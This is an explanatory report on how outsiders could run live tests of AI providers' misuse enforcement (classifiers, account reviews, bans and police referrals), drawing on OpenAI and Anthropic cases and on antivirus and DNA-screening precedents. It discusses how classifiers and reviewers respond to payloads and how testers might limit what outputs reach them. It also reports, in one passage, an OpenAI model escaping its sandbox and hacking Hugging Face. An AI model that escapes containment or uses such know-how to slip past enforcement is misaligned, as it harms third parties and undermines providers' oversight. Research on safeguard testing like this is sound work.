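# Realism and harm in live tests of AI misuse enforcement

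## What is a live-fire test of AI enforcement, and why can it do harm?

Companies that offer AI systems to the public (providers) forbid uses such as planning violence, developing weapons and sexually exploiting children. They enforce these rules by looking for users who break them, and may warn those users, restrict or close their accounts, or report them to the authorities. A live-fire test, named after military exercises with real ammunition, checks this enforcement on the real service. The tester acts like a misuser and sends requests that the provider's own systems and staff have to handle, usually without warning the staff beforehand.

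Outsiders have reason to want such tests because providers publish little about enforcement beyond totals. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made more than 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline, as Rijo noted in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). The company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. Anthropic (2026), which makes the chatbot Claude, reports banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Case studies, like those in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), cover only misuse that the company caught. Outsiders cannot tell from such figures how many misusers a provider missed.

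### The layers between a request and its consequences

As a first safeguard, providers train their models to refuse requests for instructions that would help someone do serious harm. They also use classifiers, separate programs that score the user's messages and the model's answers for signs of misuse. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes monitors that run on every product with a frontier model. When an answer looks unsafe, the system blocks it and starts an automated review, and human reviewers step in when needed.

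The next layer is account review. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff read the flagged exchange alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, since a message that seems harmless alone may be part of a worrying pattern. They can find a violation, escalate the case for closer study or dismiss the flag. This review requires stored records. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of technical means for governing AI systems in use, reports that OpenAI keeps API prompts and responses for 30 days by default, while Google's Vertex AI keeps prompt logs for 90 days when a classifier flags suspicious activity.

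If the reviewers find a serious enough violation, the provider bans the user. OpenAI says it aims to revoke access immediately, and that it may close the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* describes a milder first sanction, which OpenAI introduced in November 2026 for attempts to obtain sexualised material involving children. The user gets a warning and a 24-hour pause. Repeat violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure and a police report.

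The last layer is a report to the authorities. OpenAI notifies police when conversations point to an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It reports child exploitation to the CyberTipline, a hotline run by the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The hotline received 126,597 reports from OpenAI between January and June 2026, according to the company's *Trust & transparency*.

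A tester can measure refusals and classifiers within minutes by sending a batch of single prompts. The results reveal little about account review, bans or reports. Review relies on a history that single prompts do not create, bans often depend on staff judgement, and reports depend on a threshold the company sets as policy.

One layer of enforcement can fail while others work. The Wall Street Journal found that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons from the summer of 2025. According to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026), the chatbot gave some of them instructions at the level of a high-school student, and experts who later read the exchanges judged some "deadly accurate". Refusal failed in these cases, but OpenAI detected the users and banned them. It did not tell the police. This broke no general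 rule, because US law mostly leaves that decision to the companies, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*.

In the other case, OpenAI's automated system flagged an account in June 2025 whose user was describing scenarios of gun violence. Staff debated whether to call the police, but the company's leaders decided that the case fell short of the threshold for doing so and banned the account, according to Mother Jones' *The chilling role of ChatGPT in mass shootings and other violence* (2026). Eight months later the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. The user had evaded the ban with a second account, according to WTOP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). OpenAI wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that under its newer protocol it would refer the same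 account to police today. A test of police reporting from mid-2025 would therefore have been out of date by February 2026, even if the model still refused all the same requests.

A strict refusal can also mislead a tester. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched its model Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because dangerous work can look like ordinary research. A block there would not have shown a tester whether the company can identify a user with bad intentions.

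An outsider needs a real account to observe the later layers of enforcement. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that the prominent services require an account and that their outputs, unlike most social media posts, are not public. Researchers can download some models, such as Meta's Llama 2, and test refusals on their own machines without risking suspension. But no provider is there to review, ban or report anyone who uses such a copy.

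### Forty accounts

Suppose a tester wants to learn whether a provider bans people who seek help with a biological weapon. The tester opens 40 accounts, uses each as a would-be attacker might, and counts how many the provider closes. Using 40 accounts instead of one lets the tester roughly estimate the ban rate. If the provider closed none, its true ban rate for such accounts could still be as high as about 7% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). This estimate assumes that the 40 cases are independent. A provider that links accounts might detect one and close the rest with it, in which case the 40 closures would reflect a single detection.

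The first difficulty is choosing what to send. Questions about how vaccines work will probably trigger nothing, and if 40 accounts survived, the tester couldn't tell whether the provider misses attackers or rightly leaves students alone. A plain request for weapon instructions tests enforcement more fairly, but the model may answer it. The tester would then have dangerous instructions and might still not know whether the provider bans anyone.

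If a request is blocked, the tester often cannot tell what blocked it. Longpre and colleagues list the possibilities: a filter caught the user's message, the model declined, or the user interface cut off the answer. Further attempts would build up the kind of pattern that account reviewers look for, and would also give the model more chances to answer.

After waiting a month, the tester can't tell from outside whether an account that is still open escaped notice or was flagged and then cleared by a reviewer. If the tester waits longer, the provider may change its defences. NTI's *Risky Business* describes a rapid-response operation at OpenAI that patches weaknesses as the company finds them, so the last of the 40 accounts may face a different system from the first.

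A closed account is a clearer signal, but the tester may not learn why it was closed. Anthropic, for example, also acts against accounts that break its rules on supported regions, and any provider might close a group of new accounts because they appear to have been opened in bulk. The tester would need to compare the test accounts with harmless ones opened in the same way.

Police reports are harder still to observe, because the tester may hear of one only when officers call. Unconvincing accounts will not lead to a report, which leaves the question open, but convincing ones may start a real investigation. If the provider were OpenAI and it referred all 40 accounts to police, those referrals would equal nearly a fifth of the roughly 200 it made in the third quarter of 2026.

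### Who or what gets hurt

Some of the harm comes from the output itself, because dangerous instructions remain dangerous whatever the reason for obtaining them. Someone must then store them, delete them or decide who may read them. Dance reports in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected chatbot answers that he felt were too dangerous to share.

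A test can also harm people and systems that had no part in it. OpenAI's *Safety checks* warns developers that repeated violations can lead to their whole organisation losing access, so a tester who works through a university's account could cut off colleagues in unrelated fields. The risk grows when an AI system can act as well as write. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* recounts that in July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox (an isolated environment meant to contain it), reached the open internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A tester who asks an AI agent to attack a live target puts third parties at similar risk, although that incident was not a test of enforcement.

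The remaining harm is wasted effort by reviewers and police. About a dozen OpenAI employees debated the one account in the Tumbler Ridge case, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. Forty test accounts that looked equally serious could occupy such a group for a long time and might delay a real case. Needless police involvement also distresses the people involved and their families. OpenAI says it weighs this distress before it reports anyone, according to 444's *Hónapokkal azelőtt, hogy a 18 éves kanadai lövöldöző megölt nyolc embert* (2026).

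Reviewers cannot reliably avoid this work, because a good test looks like real misuse. The Romanian report *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș* says the Journal could not establish whether the bioweapon conversations were genuine attempts or people probing the system's limits. Pearl reads the Journal's investigation as strongly implying real use.

These harms can occur separately. If the model refuses a request, it produces no dangerous text, but a reviewer may still spend an afternoon on it. If the model answers and nobody flags the request, the tester has the instructions even though no reviewer lost any time.

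### The request and the answer

The payload of a test request is the part that makes it harmful or makes it look harmful. A hazardous output is an answer that is dangerous or illegal to possess, view or share. A test may need a payload but not a hazardous output. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's system flagged what the user had written about gun violence, and the ban did not depend on the model having given the user a weapon recipe.

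The tester with 40 accounts is in much the same position. The provider has to see an apparent attempt to get help with a biological weapon, but the tester has no use for the help. A refusal is the best outcome at this point, because the provider still has a record of the payload and the tester receives nothing dangerous. However, the tester cannot control whether the model refuses.

Some parts of the system can be tested only if the model gives a harmful answer. A classifier that scans outputs, for example, can't flag a harmful one until the model has produced it, even if the user never sees it. Reviewers may also treat a user who obtained working instructions more severely than one who got nothing. If so, a test made up entirely of refused requests would understate the provider's response to successful misuse.

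The request can also be harmful by itself. It may contain dangerous details that the tester supplied, and in some jurisdictions it is a crime to knowingly ask for certain content, most clearly child sexual abuse material, even for research.

### Permission to test

Live-fire tests usually breach the provider's terms of service. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to protect researchers who evaluate their systems in good faith. They knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They proposed a legal safe harbour, in which a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its rules for disclosing vulnerabilities, and a technical safe harbour, in which it would avoid penalising their accounts and would restore any it wrongly suspended. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting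 a safe harbour that month, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

Advance protection from suspension suits most safety research, but it would defeat a test of enforcement, because a tester cannot find out whether a provider bans misusers if the provider has already agreed not to ban the test account. For live-fire tests, it would be better to restore the account afterwards. The legal promise covers only civil claims, because a company cannot waive the criminal law.

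Researchers have since gained some protection. OpenAI extended its own safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues still found its scope ambiguous. The US Copyright Office declined to create an exemption for research on AI trustworthiness, but said that the ban on circumventing copyright protections does not cover several common testing techniques (Center for Cybersecurity Policy, *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office*). In January 2026 the security company HackerOne launched a standard set of authorisations and legal protections for good-faith AI testing (SiliconANGLE, *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*, 2026). Such a framework helps only if the company being tested accepts it.

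*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) goes further for invited evaluators, proposing that their agreement with the developer include legal protection. A tester who opens 40 accounts without telling the provider has no such agreement and still depends largely on the provider's goodwill.

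## What does it take to set off real enforcement?

Before opening 40 accounts, the tester needs to know what behaviour a provider acts on. Providers keep their exact triggers private but describe some of their bans. In a few of these cases, the content of one request seems to have been enough for a ban. In most, staff also weighed the user's other requests, signs of the user's identity and location, and attempts to hide them.

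### From one request to a whole account

The content of a request can be enough on its own to set off enforcement when the request has no innocent explanation. For example, OpenAI can impose a 24-hour pause after a user's first attempt to obtain sexualised material involving children.

Most requests are less clear, and the user's purpose matters more. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a user who asked ChatGPT for help writing a proposal for a surveillance tool that would compare transport bookings with police records to give early warning when people classed as "Uyghur-related" and high-risk were travelling. The user never asked ChatGPT to build the tool, and OpenAI could not confirm that any Chinese government body had used one like it. OpenAI banned the user, who it thought was probably connected to a government entity. Writing a proposal is an ordinary task, so the ban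 presumably depended on what the proposal was for and who seemed to want it.

Evidence about identity is often incomplete. In a separate edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI concluded from several indicators "taken together" that a set of accounts probably served the interests of the Chinese Communist Party, but it could not establish which institution the operators worked for.

Some violations become visible only across many requests. Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 describes a Russian procurement manager who used Claude to source goods with both civilian and military uses. Each request for quotes, tender document and supplier search seemed mundane. The report also describes a Chinese studio that ran dating apps with more than 4,700 AI personas and told customers they were talking to humans. No single exchange revealed the deception. Most of the studio's accounts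 came through proxy networks, which hide a user's location, and Anthropic says it often disrupts such accounts through its general detection of account abuse.

A user's location can also be a reason for a ban in itself. When Anthropic closed the account of someone in China who was drafting specifications for an anti-torpedo weapon, it cited both its policy on supported regions and its rule against weapons development.

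A ban can then spread from one account to others. When Anthropic says it "disrupted" a weapons operation, it means it banned every account it could link to the people involved. One Russian group developing a drone swarm had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Under Anthropic's definition, the ban would have covered those eight as well.

### Anthropic's five biology cases

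The report also contains five case studies of biological research that could support weapons development. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim they intended harm. Readers could easily miss this in headlines such as CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

The first case shows how an investigation can grow. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for a project to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades the immune system. Such research can help develop vaccines but can also make a virus more dangerous. The application suggested that civilians were doing the research, but the work would take place at a military institute.

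Although the classifier had blocked every exchange about the project, Anthropic investigated further because the combination of content and institution concerned it. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from regions Anthropic does not serve. Anthropic banned all the associated accounts and shared its findings with government authorities and other AI companies, but the platform's operator regained access within days.

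The five cases differ in how much the classifier blocked and in the reason that Anthropic gives for the ban:

| Research | What the classifier did | Signs of concealment | Specific reason given for the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya grant application | Blocked every exchange | Platform that evaded regional blocks | None |
| Experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models | Hidden location, privacy email service | None |
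| Grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Allowed it | Anonymised access, links to accounts already banned | None |
| Collection of venom toxins and software to optimise them | Allowed most of it | Evasion of regional blocks | Regional policy |
| Redesign of toxins for a national programme | Allowed most of it | Evasion of regional blocks, deliberately vague progress reports | Regional policy |

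The classifier allowed most of the toxin work by design. Anthropic built it to keep novices from making known biological weapons, but these researchers were studying new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. The classifier allowed the orthopoxvirus application because the project focused on weakening the virus. The account used for the application belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen customers, one of whom had drafted the entire application with Claude in about an hour.

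Concealment therefore mattered a great deal. It appears in all five cases, and in the two toxin cases the stated reason for the ban is unrelated to biology. A regional violation is also easier to establish, because the provider does not have to prove that ambiguous research is dangerous. The content may still have drawn the investigators' attention, since Anthropic does not explain how it found most of these accounts.

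The cases cannot show how often concealment matters across all bans, because Anthropic chose them as its most notable and novel examples and they make up a tiny part of the total. They do suggest a problem for testers, because a tester who uses Claude openly from a supported country lacks the one warning sign that all five cases share.

### The ChatGPT users who asked about poisons

Less is known about why OpenAI banned the users in the Wall Street Journal's investigation. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) dates the investigation to 25 July 2026. The Journal relied on current and former employees of AI companies, policy advisers and weapons researchers. Pearl notes that OpenAI told the Journal most of the queries concerned poisons.

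According to Mediafax's account of *WSJ* reporting, users asked ChatGPT how to make pathogens airborne and how to alter the measles virus so that the vaccine would no longer work, and it gave them instructions. Another user received detailed instructions for making the poison ricin and then mentioned killing his parents.

The accounts of the Journal's reporting do not explain how OpenAI detected the conversations or whether one question was enough for a ban. They do suggest why OpenAI might rely on bans rather than refusals. According to The Decoder, executives told staff that the models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. A provider that makes this choice has to catch more misuse after the model has answered.

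Mediafax reports that it is unclear whether some users were only testing limits. This may not apply to ChatGPT users, since the remark comes right after a sentence about similar requests to Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. If it does, some of the people OpenAI banned may have been testers.

### When a provider tells the police

A provider can ban a user for breaking its rules, even if no one is in danger. OpenAI's published threshold for telling the police is higher and requires an imminent and credible risk to others. A user with a credible but distant plan might therefore be banned but not reported.

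A tester cannot predict what the company will do from the wording alone. The ricin user's remark about his parents did not lead to a report, and the press accounts give no reason. The company's practice can also change, as the Tumbler Ridge case showed.

Anthropic's September report gives no comparable threshold. The company says it shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate" and mentions law enforcement action only for "the most extreme cases". It also says that if malicious uses of biology were always obvious, it would report those users to the relevant authorities. It did inform government authorities in the chikungunya case, but they may not have included the police. If someone tested Claude and the police never visited, the report would give them no clear standard for deciding that enforcement had failed.

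### Why it matters who asks

A student, a vaccine developer and someone who plans to release a virus could all ask the same question about how the virus evades the immune system and receive the same answer. The danger depends on what they intend and what they already have. The answer is of little use to a person without a laboratory, but it might supply the missing step to a skilled group that has the virus and the equipment.

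Even the person asking may not know what the work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet programme that ultimately aimed to produce biological weapons. It employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. A reviewer who correctly judged such a scientist to be sincere would still misjudge the risk.

Rough arithmetic shows why providers look for further evidence. Suppose 100,000 people ask a certain question and ten of them mean harm. Banning everyone who asks would remove 9,999 harmless users for each harmful one. Now suppose half of the harmful users also show some other warning sign, while only one in a thousand harmless users does. Banning only the people who also show that sign would remove five harmful users and about 100 harmless ones, or about 20 harmless users for each harmful one, but it would miss the other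 five harmful users. These figures are invented, and the real ones would vary with the question and the sign.

Affiliation can also mislead. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity that it associated with adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

One response is to check who users are before they ask questions. Anthropic concludes that the most capable biology tools should go only to people in trusted-user programmes. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), the former US assistant secretary of defense Andy Weber also calls for limiting these tools to trusted researchers. OpenAI already runs programmes that place fewer automated restrictions on approved researchers and organisations, according to IBTimes UK. Under such a system, a verified virologist could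 get an answer to a question that the provider blocks for everyone else. Testers using anonymous accounts would then learn little about how the provider supervises the users it trusts most.

### Imitating a person as well as a request

Enforcement may not require an alarming sentence, and one such sentence from a new account may not be enough to set it off. The procurement manager lost his account although his individual requests looked ordinary. A filter may also block a sentence for its wording without anyone looking further, so a tester who sent one such sentence from each of forty accounts would mostly be testing the filter.

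The tester therefore has to imitate a person. They need a believable reason for their questions, other conversations that fit it, and enough time for a pattern to form. Anthropic's bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Few outsiders could maintain 40 such personas, and convincing ones could lead to false police reports.

The choice of character also limits what the result can show. Anthropic regards openly malicious intent as a sign that the user is probably not very sophisticated, because skilled misusers make their work look legitimate. A provider might ban every test account that announces a plan to poison someone and still miss a state-backed laboratory. Reporting the ban rate for those test accounts as the provider's rate for biological misuse in general would be misleading.

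To find out whether the provider reacts to a worrying question alone, a worrying history alone or only to both together, the tester could divide the 40 accounts into four groups. One group would have both, one only the question, one only the history, and one neither. But each group would then have just ten accounts. If the provider banned none of the ten, its true ban rate for that group could still be as high as about 26% (at 95% confidence), compared with 7% for a single group of 40. A useful comparison would need many more accounts.

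The harmless comparison accounts can also give misleading results. A provider that bans every account it can link to an offender might close them too, and the tester could wrongly conclude that it often bans innocent users. Accounts opened under a real name would look less suspicious than accounts with invented identities, but a reviewer who recognises the name as a safety researcher's may dismiss the flag.

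No one appears to have published a live test of account bans, even a simple one that doesn't solve these problems. Anthropic's case studies begin with accounts the company had already caught, and the Journal's investigation concerns conversations OpenAI already knew about. Longpre and colleagues describe suspensions of researchers who were studying other things. None of this evidence shows what share of misusing accounts a provider bans, how long it takes, or how many harmless users it also bans.

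## What can testers send instead of a truly harmful request?

Sending a plainly harmful request risks getting a harmful answer, even from a careful provider. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's requirement that a model answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry before release. If the tester's 40 accounts each sent one such question to a model that only just met this standard, about two of them would get an answer.

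The tester can lower this risk by replacing the harmful part of the request with a substitute payload. But enforcement reacts to signs of harm, so a safer payload may also trigger a weaker response. People who test antivirus software and DNA suppliers faced this problem long before ChatGPT existed, and their experience shows where substitutes work and where they give misleading results.

### A marker that both sides have agreed on

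A tester can send a harmless signal that the defender has promised to treat as hostile. Antivirus companies have shared one since the 1990s. The EICAR test file, named after the European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research, is a string of 68 ordinary characters that anyone can type into a text editor. When run, it only displays a message with its own name, but most antivirus programs react to it as if it were a virus. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* compares testing with a real virus to setting fire to an office dustbin to see whether the smoke detector works.

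AMTSO, an industry body for antivirus testing, says in *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016) that the file's creators wanted something a helpdesk worker could read to a customer over the telephone. The customer could then check that the antivirus program was running, see what warning it gave and find out whether the network administrator got an alert. Some companies use the file to stage a virus incident and rehearse their response. Professional testers use it too. Grooten says in *Throwback Thursday* (2018) that scanning the file is one of the first things his laboratory does when setting up an antivirus product.

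All these uses test what happens after detection. Detecting the file shows that a scanner is "awake", as AMTSO puts it, but doesn't prove that it can detect any real virus. The scanner only has to match a fixed string of characters to detect the file, but it has to recognise new malware by other means, such as how the malware behaves.

Attackers can also use a marker to disguise a real attack as a test. One worm began with the EICAR characters, and many antivirus programs mistook it for the test file. In 2003 EICAR tightened the file's definition so that only blank space could follow the 68 characters.

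Anthropic used to publish a similar marker for Claude. An earlier version of its developer guide, *Handle streaming refusals*, gave a string of text that always triggered a refusal, so that developers could check that their applications handled refusals properly. But anyone who could insert the string into a document Claude was reading could stop Claude from responding. Anthropic had disabled the string by May 2026, according to Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, and the current guide no longer includes it.

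That string tested a developer's application, not how Anthropic treats misusers. For an account-level test, a provider and an outside auditor could agree on a secret phrase that counts as a serious violation. The auditor could send the phrase from an ordinary account and learn whether the flag reached a reviewer, how long the review took and whether a ban extended to linked accounts.

The phrase would not show whether the classifiers recognise real misuse. It would also be a poor test of the reviewers' judgement, because reviewers who don't know the phrase would see nothing wrong with the conversation, and those who do would realise it was a test.

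### A benign task that resembles a harmful one

AI researchers often use harmless questions to estimate whether a model could help someone make a weapon. WMDP-Bio, a widely used public multiple-choice test, covers what *Deep Ignorance* (2025) calls "biothreat-related yet harmless knowledge". *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biological tasks, is designed to reveal as little dangerous information as possible while measuring abilities that an attacker could use.

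Such questions can measure ability because harmless and harmful laboratory work require many of the same skills. They are much less useful for testing enforcement, since a difficult question doesn't necessarily look like misuse. OpenAI's study *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) used several sets of biology questions, most of them benign. Its safety-trained model refused a large share of the questions in only one set.

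Testers can use benign questions to measure false alarms. Richter (2026), in *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization*, wrote 73 science questions in a beginner's language, on subjects from astronomy to microbiology, and put them to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A good answer to any of them would normally include quantities such as times, temperatures or volumes, so Richter counted the numbers in each reply. Claude wrongly blocked three questions (about 4%), which were about storing protein samples and growing bacteria.

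ChatGPT's text answers to more than half of the questions contained no numbers. Richter treats this as excessive moderation, but it is weaker evidence of that than a refusal would be. The pictures ChatGPT supplied were often correct, and the questions were general and didn't ask for numbers, so the model may simply have answered in general terms.

False alarms also change as providers adjust their classifiers. Richter tested Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that useful biology can still trigger the company's classifiers, but that the company measures few false alarms in this category as of September 2026.

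Questions like Richter's would suit the harmless comparison accounts in the 40-account test. Standard biosecurity prompt sets come closer to the boundary, but testers need to check which prompts are harmless. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) contains 542 prompts written by 15 specialists. A model should answer 144 of them and refuse the other 398 when they come from the general public. Only the 144 are benign substitutes, because the rest are real requests for sensitive information, which a model will provide if it fails to refuse. The specialists varied the tone, length and wording of the prompts so that a model could not do well just by reacting to alarming words.

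An enforcement test could borrow the design of *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), which uses 47 sets of three prompts. The prompts in each set frame the task the same way, but one is benign, one borderline and one dual-use, meaning it could serve either research or misuse. A tester could likewise give three groups of accounts the same persona and task and vary only the biological risk. If the provider banned one group far more often than the others, the content would be the likely reason. Some accounts would still have to send the riskiest version.

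Testers also commonly keep the task but replace a dangerous microbe with a safer one. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, warn that this substitution can misrepresent what a model knows. Researchers have published less about laboratory work with the plague bacterium than with *E. coli*, for example, but far more about its history as a weapon. Their set of 1,010 prompts therefore includes real biological warfare agents, and one version leaves the name of the bacterium blank for the user to fill in.

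The swap could matter even more in an enforcement test. A reviewer may notice a request because it names the plague bacterium, which a question about *E. coli* would not do. Researchers have no settled way to decide how close a stand-in has to be, although *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) sketches a method for scoring how similar two tasks are.

### A real payload with the danger removed

In 2006 James Randerson, a science journalist at the British newspaper The Guardian, set out to show how easily someone could order a dangerous virus's DNA by post. He first emailed Drew Endy, a researcher at MIT, and the two later made their correspondence public (Randerson and Endy, 2006). The Guardian ran the story five weeks after his first email.

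Randerson had ordered a piece of smallpox DNA 78 letters long. The whole genome has about 185,000 letters (The Register, 2006), so his piece was roughly one part in 2,400. His newspaper also had three small changes made to the sequence to make it harmless, according to Trend's *Deadly viruses can be assembled with purchases over the Internet* (2006). VH Bio, a company in the north of England, posted the DNA to his home.

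The delivery looked alarming, but it could not show on its own whether the supplier, VH Bio, had judged the order safe or never checked it. VH Bio's chairman told The Register that the chance of making smallpox from the fragment was "infinitesimal", and a supplier that checked the order carefully might have shipped it for that reason. BioEd Online's *Newspaper investigation highlights bioterror fears* reports that VH Bio did not use software to compare the sequence with the genomes of dangerous microbes, so the test did expose a gap.

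AMTSO makes the same objection to an antivirus test from the 1990s, Doren Rosenthal's Virus Simulator. The simulator was based on the false premise that a program able to detect a real virus should also detect an imitation. Some reviewers used it to compare products, which pushed antivirus companies to detect the imitation to avoid lower scores. An AI provider could likewise learn to catch a well-known dummy payload without getting better at catching misusers.

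A later test of DNA suppliers involved much more danger. With the FBI's approval, Kevin Esvelt's team at MIT ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, from 38 companies. Esvelt (2024) testified to the US Senate that 36 of them shipped DNA. The customer used a pseudonym, had no connection with influenza research and lied about their employer. The University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC) reports that the team also obtained the genetic material for the poison ricin, and that the results apply to screening in October 2023.

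This result is harder to dismiss than the Guardian's. Esvelt explains in *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* that some of the suppliers did check orders for hazardous sequences and still sent the fragments. The material was also closer to what an attacker would need. No single fragment was a virus, but together they were enough to make the virus three times over. Assembling the pieces would have completed the payload, so the testers ended up holding the hazard that the suppliers were supposed to keep from them.

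Neither test was designed to distinguish a weak check on the customer from a weak check on the DNA. *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), describes a plan to do so in 2024 and 2025. EBRC would place orders through customers with different attributes and for sequences with different levels of risk, then see how suppliers checked the buyer, checked the sequence and followed up. Dividing the 40 accounts into four groups uses the same approach.

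Suppliers also use different screening methods. *Progress Prospects on a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* argues for a common set of test sequences because each tool has its own algorithm and reference database. AI providers' classifiers presumably differ too, so one company's classifier may flag a dummy request that another's does not.

The closest equivalent for a chatbot is a request in which the user seems serious and the technical detail looks real, but the plan contains a mistake that would make it fail. Unlike a DNA supplier, which ships what the customer ordered, a chatbot may correct the mistake and give the tester a working plan. AI companies measure this skill. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes BioLP-bench, a test in which researchers insert one mistake that would ruin a laboratory protocol and ask the model to find it.

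An invented organism would be safer because no correct version of the plan exists. But the model might still offer general techniques that apply to real organisms, and a reviewer who noticed that the organism was invented could reasonably assume the user was a novelist and dismiss the request.

### A hazard that is already public or obsolete

A tester can send a real request about a subject where the answer would add little to what anyone can already find, such as the history of a state weapons programme or a flaw in software that almost nobody still runs. The request can name a real pathogen or attack, so that classifiers and reviewers have real content to respond to.

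Published information can be more dangerous than it seems. US government researchers published the genome of the 1918 virus in 2005. Almost two decades later, Esvelt still thought it unwise to assume that the virus could not cause another pandemic, and his team sought the FBI's approval before ordering its DNA. A chatbot can also add to public information by gathering scattered facts, putting them in order and answering follow-up questions. Testers should judge the danger of the whole answer they might receive rather than of each fact separately.

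If the hazard is common knowledge, the provider may be right to do nothing. Marshall and colleagues include questions about well-known facts on risky subjects among the prompts a model should always answer. They call these prompts "close-to-boundary" because they help mark where acceptable questions end. A tester who sent only such questions could not count every account left open as an enforcement failure.

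The result of a test with an old or public hazard means more if the user also states an intention to hurt someone. A familiar method can meet OpenAI's threshold for telling the police as easily as a secret one, and in the Tumbler Ridge case, descriptions of gun violence triggered a flag though they involved no specialist knowledge. Old and public hazards are therefore more useful for testing how a provider handles dangerous people than for testing whether its classifiers recognise obscure science. Tests that use them are also more likely to start a police investigation than their harmless content suggests.

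### People who agree to be the target

Some misuse targets a particular person. Someone might use an AI system to make a sexualised image of a former partner, imitate a colleague or write threatening messages to a neighbour. In these cases the tester can send a realistic request about someone who has consented to be the target.

Suppose a tester uploads a photograph of herself to an image generator and asks for a sexualised version. The provider doesn't know who is in the picture or whether she agreed, so its model and classifiers face the same kind of request an abuser would send. If they fail, the tester receives a sexualised image of herself, a risk she accepted.

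The volunteer has to agree to the upload and also accept that the provider may store the image, its staff may look at it, and a leak could spread it further. Such images are hard to withdraw once they have spread. An organisation should therefore be reluctant to ask its own junior staff, who may find it difficult to say no.

If a tester uses her own photograph and the account's name or earlier uploads identify her, a reviewer may also conclude that she is editing pictures of herself and close the case. A consenting colleague's photograph avoids this problem. The tester can make the violation even clearer by writing that the person in the picture has not agreed. This statement is false, but an honest abuser would say the same thing, and it rules out the innocent explanation that the person consented.

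Using consenting volunteers as targets has limits. A provider may protect celebrities by recognising their faces, and a test with unknown people would miss that protection. An abuser who targets dozens of people creates a pattern that a tester could reproduce only with dozens of volunteers. Police who receive a report of threats against a tester's colleague won't know that the colleague agreed to them. Consent also doesn't exempt testers from the law on child sexual abuse material.

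### A real request stopped before the answer arrives

The tester can also keep the payload unchanged and try to stop the answer from being delivered. The provider can still act on the request, as Anthropic did in the chikungunya case after its classifier blocked every exchange.

A tester needs a method that works even when the provider doesn't block the request. One option is a program that receives the account's replies and deletes them before the tester can read them. The model would write its full answer, so a classifier that scans outputs would have real text to examine. But the answer would still reach the tester's equipment, and deleting it afterwards may not satisfy a law that forbids possession.

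Testers can also limit the length of the reply, since developers who connect their software to Claude set a maximum length for each answer. With a limit of a few words, testers might see that the model had started to comply while getting almost nothing of use. But an output classifier would have very little text to classify, and a reviewer might wonder why anyone would want such short answers.

The provider could instead agree to withhold all answers from the test accounts. This would protect the tester best, because nothing dangerous would leave the provider's systems. But someone at the company would have to know which accounts were involved and keep that from the reviewers, so a tester could not use this method to surprise the whole company.

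The provider's safeguards may intervene too late to protect the tester. According to Anthropic's documentation, a classifier can stop Claude partway through a reply, and developers should discard whatever has already arrived. Developers can also set their software to send refused requests automatically to another Claude model. A tester should switch this off, since the second model might answer.

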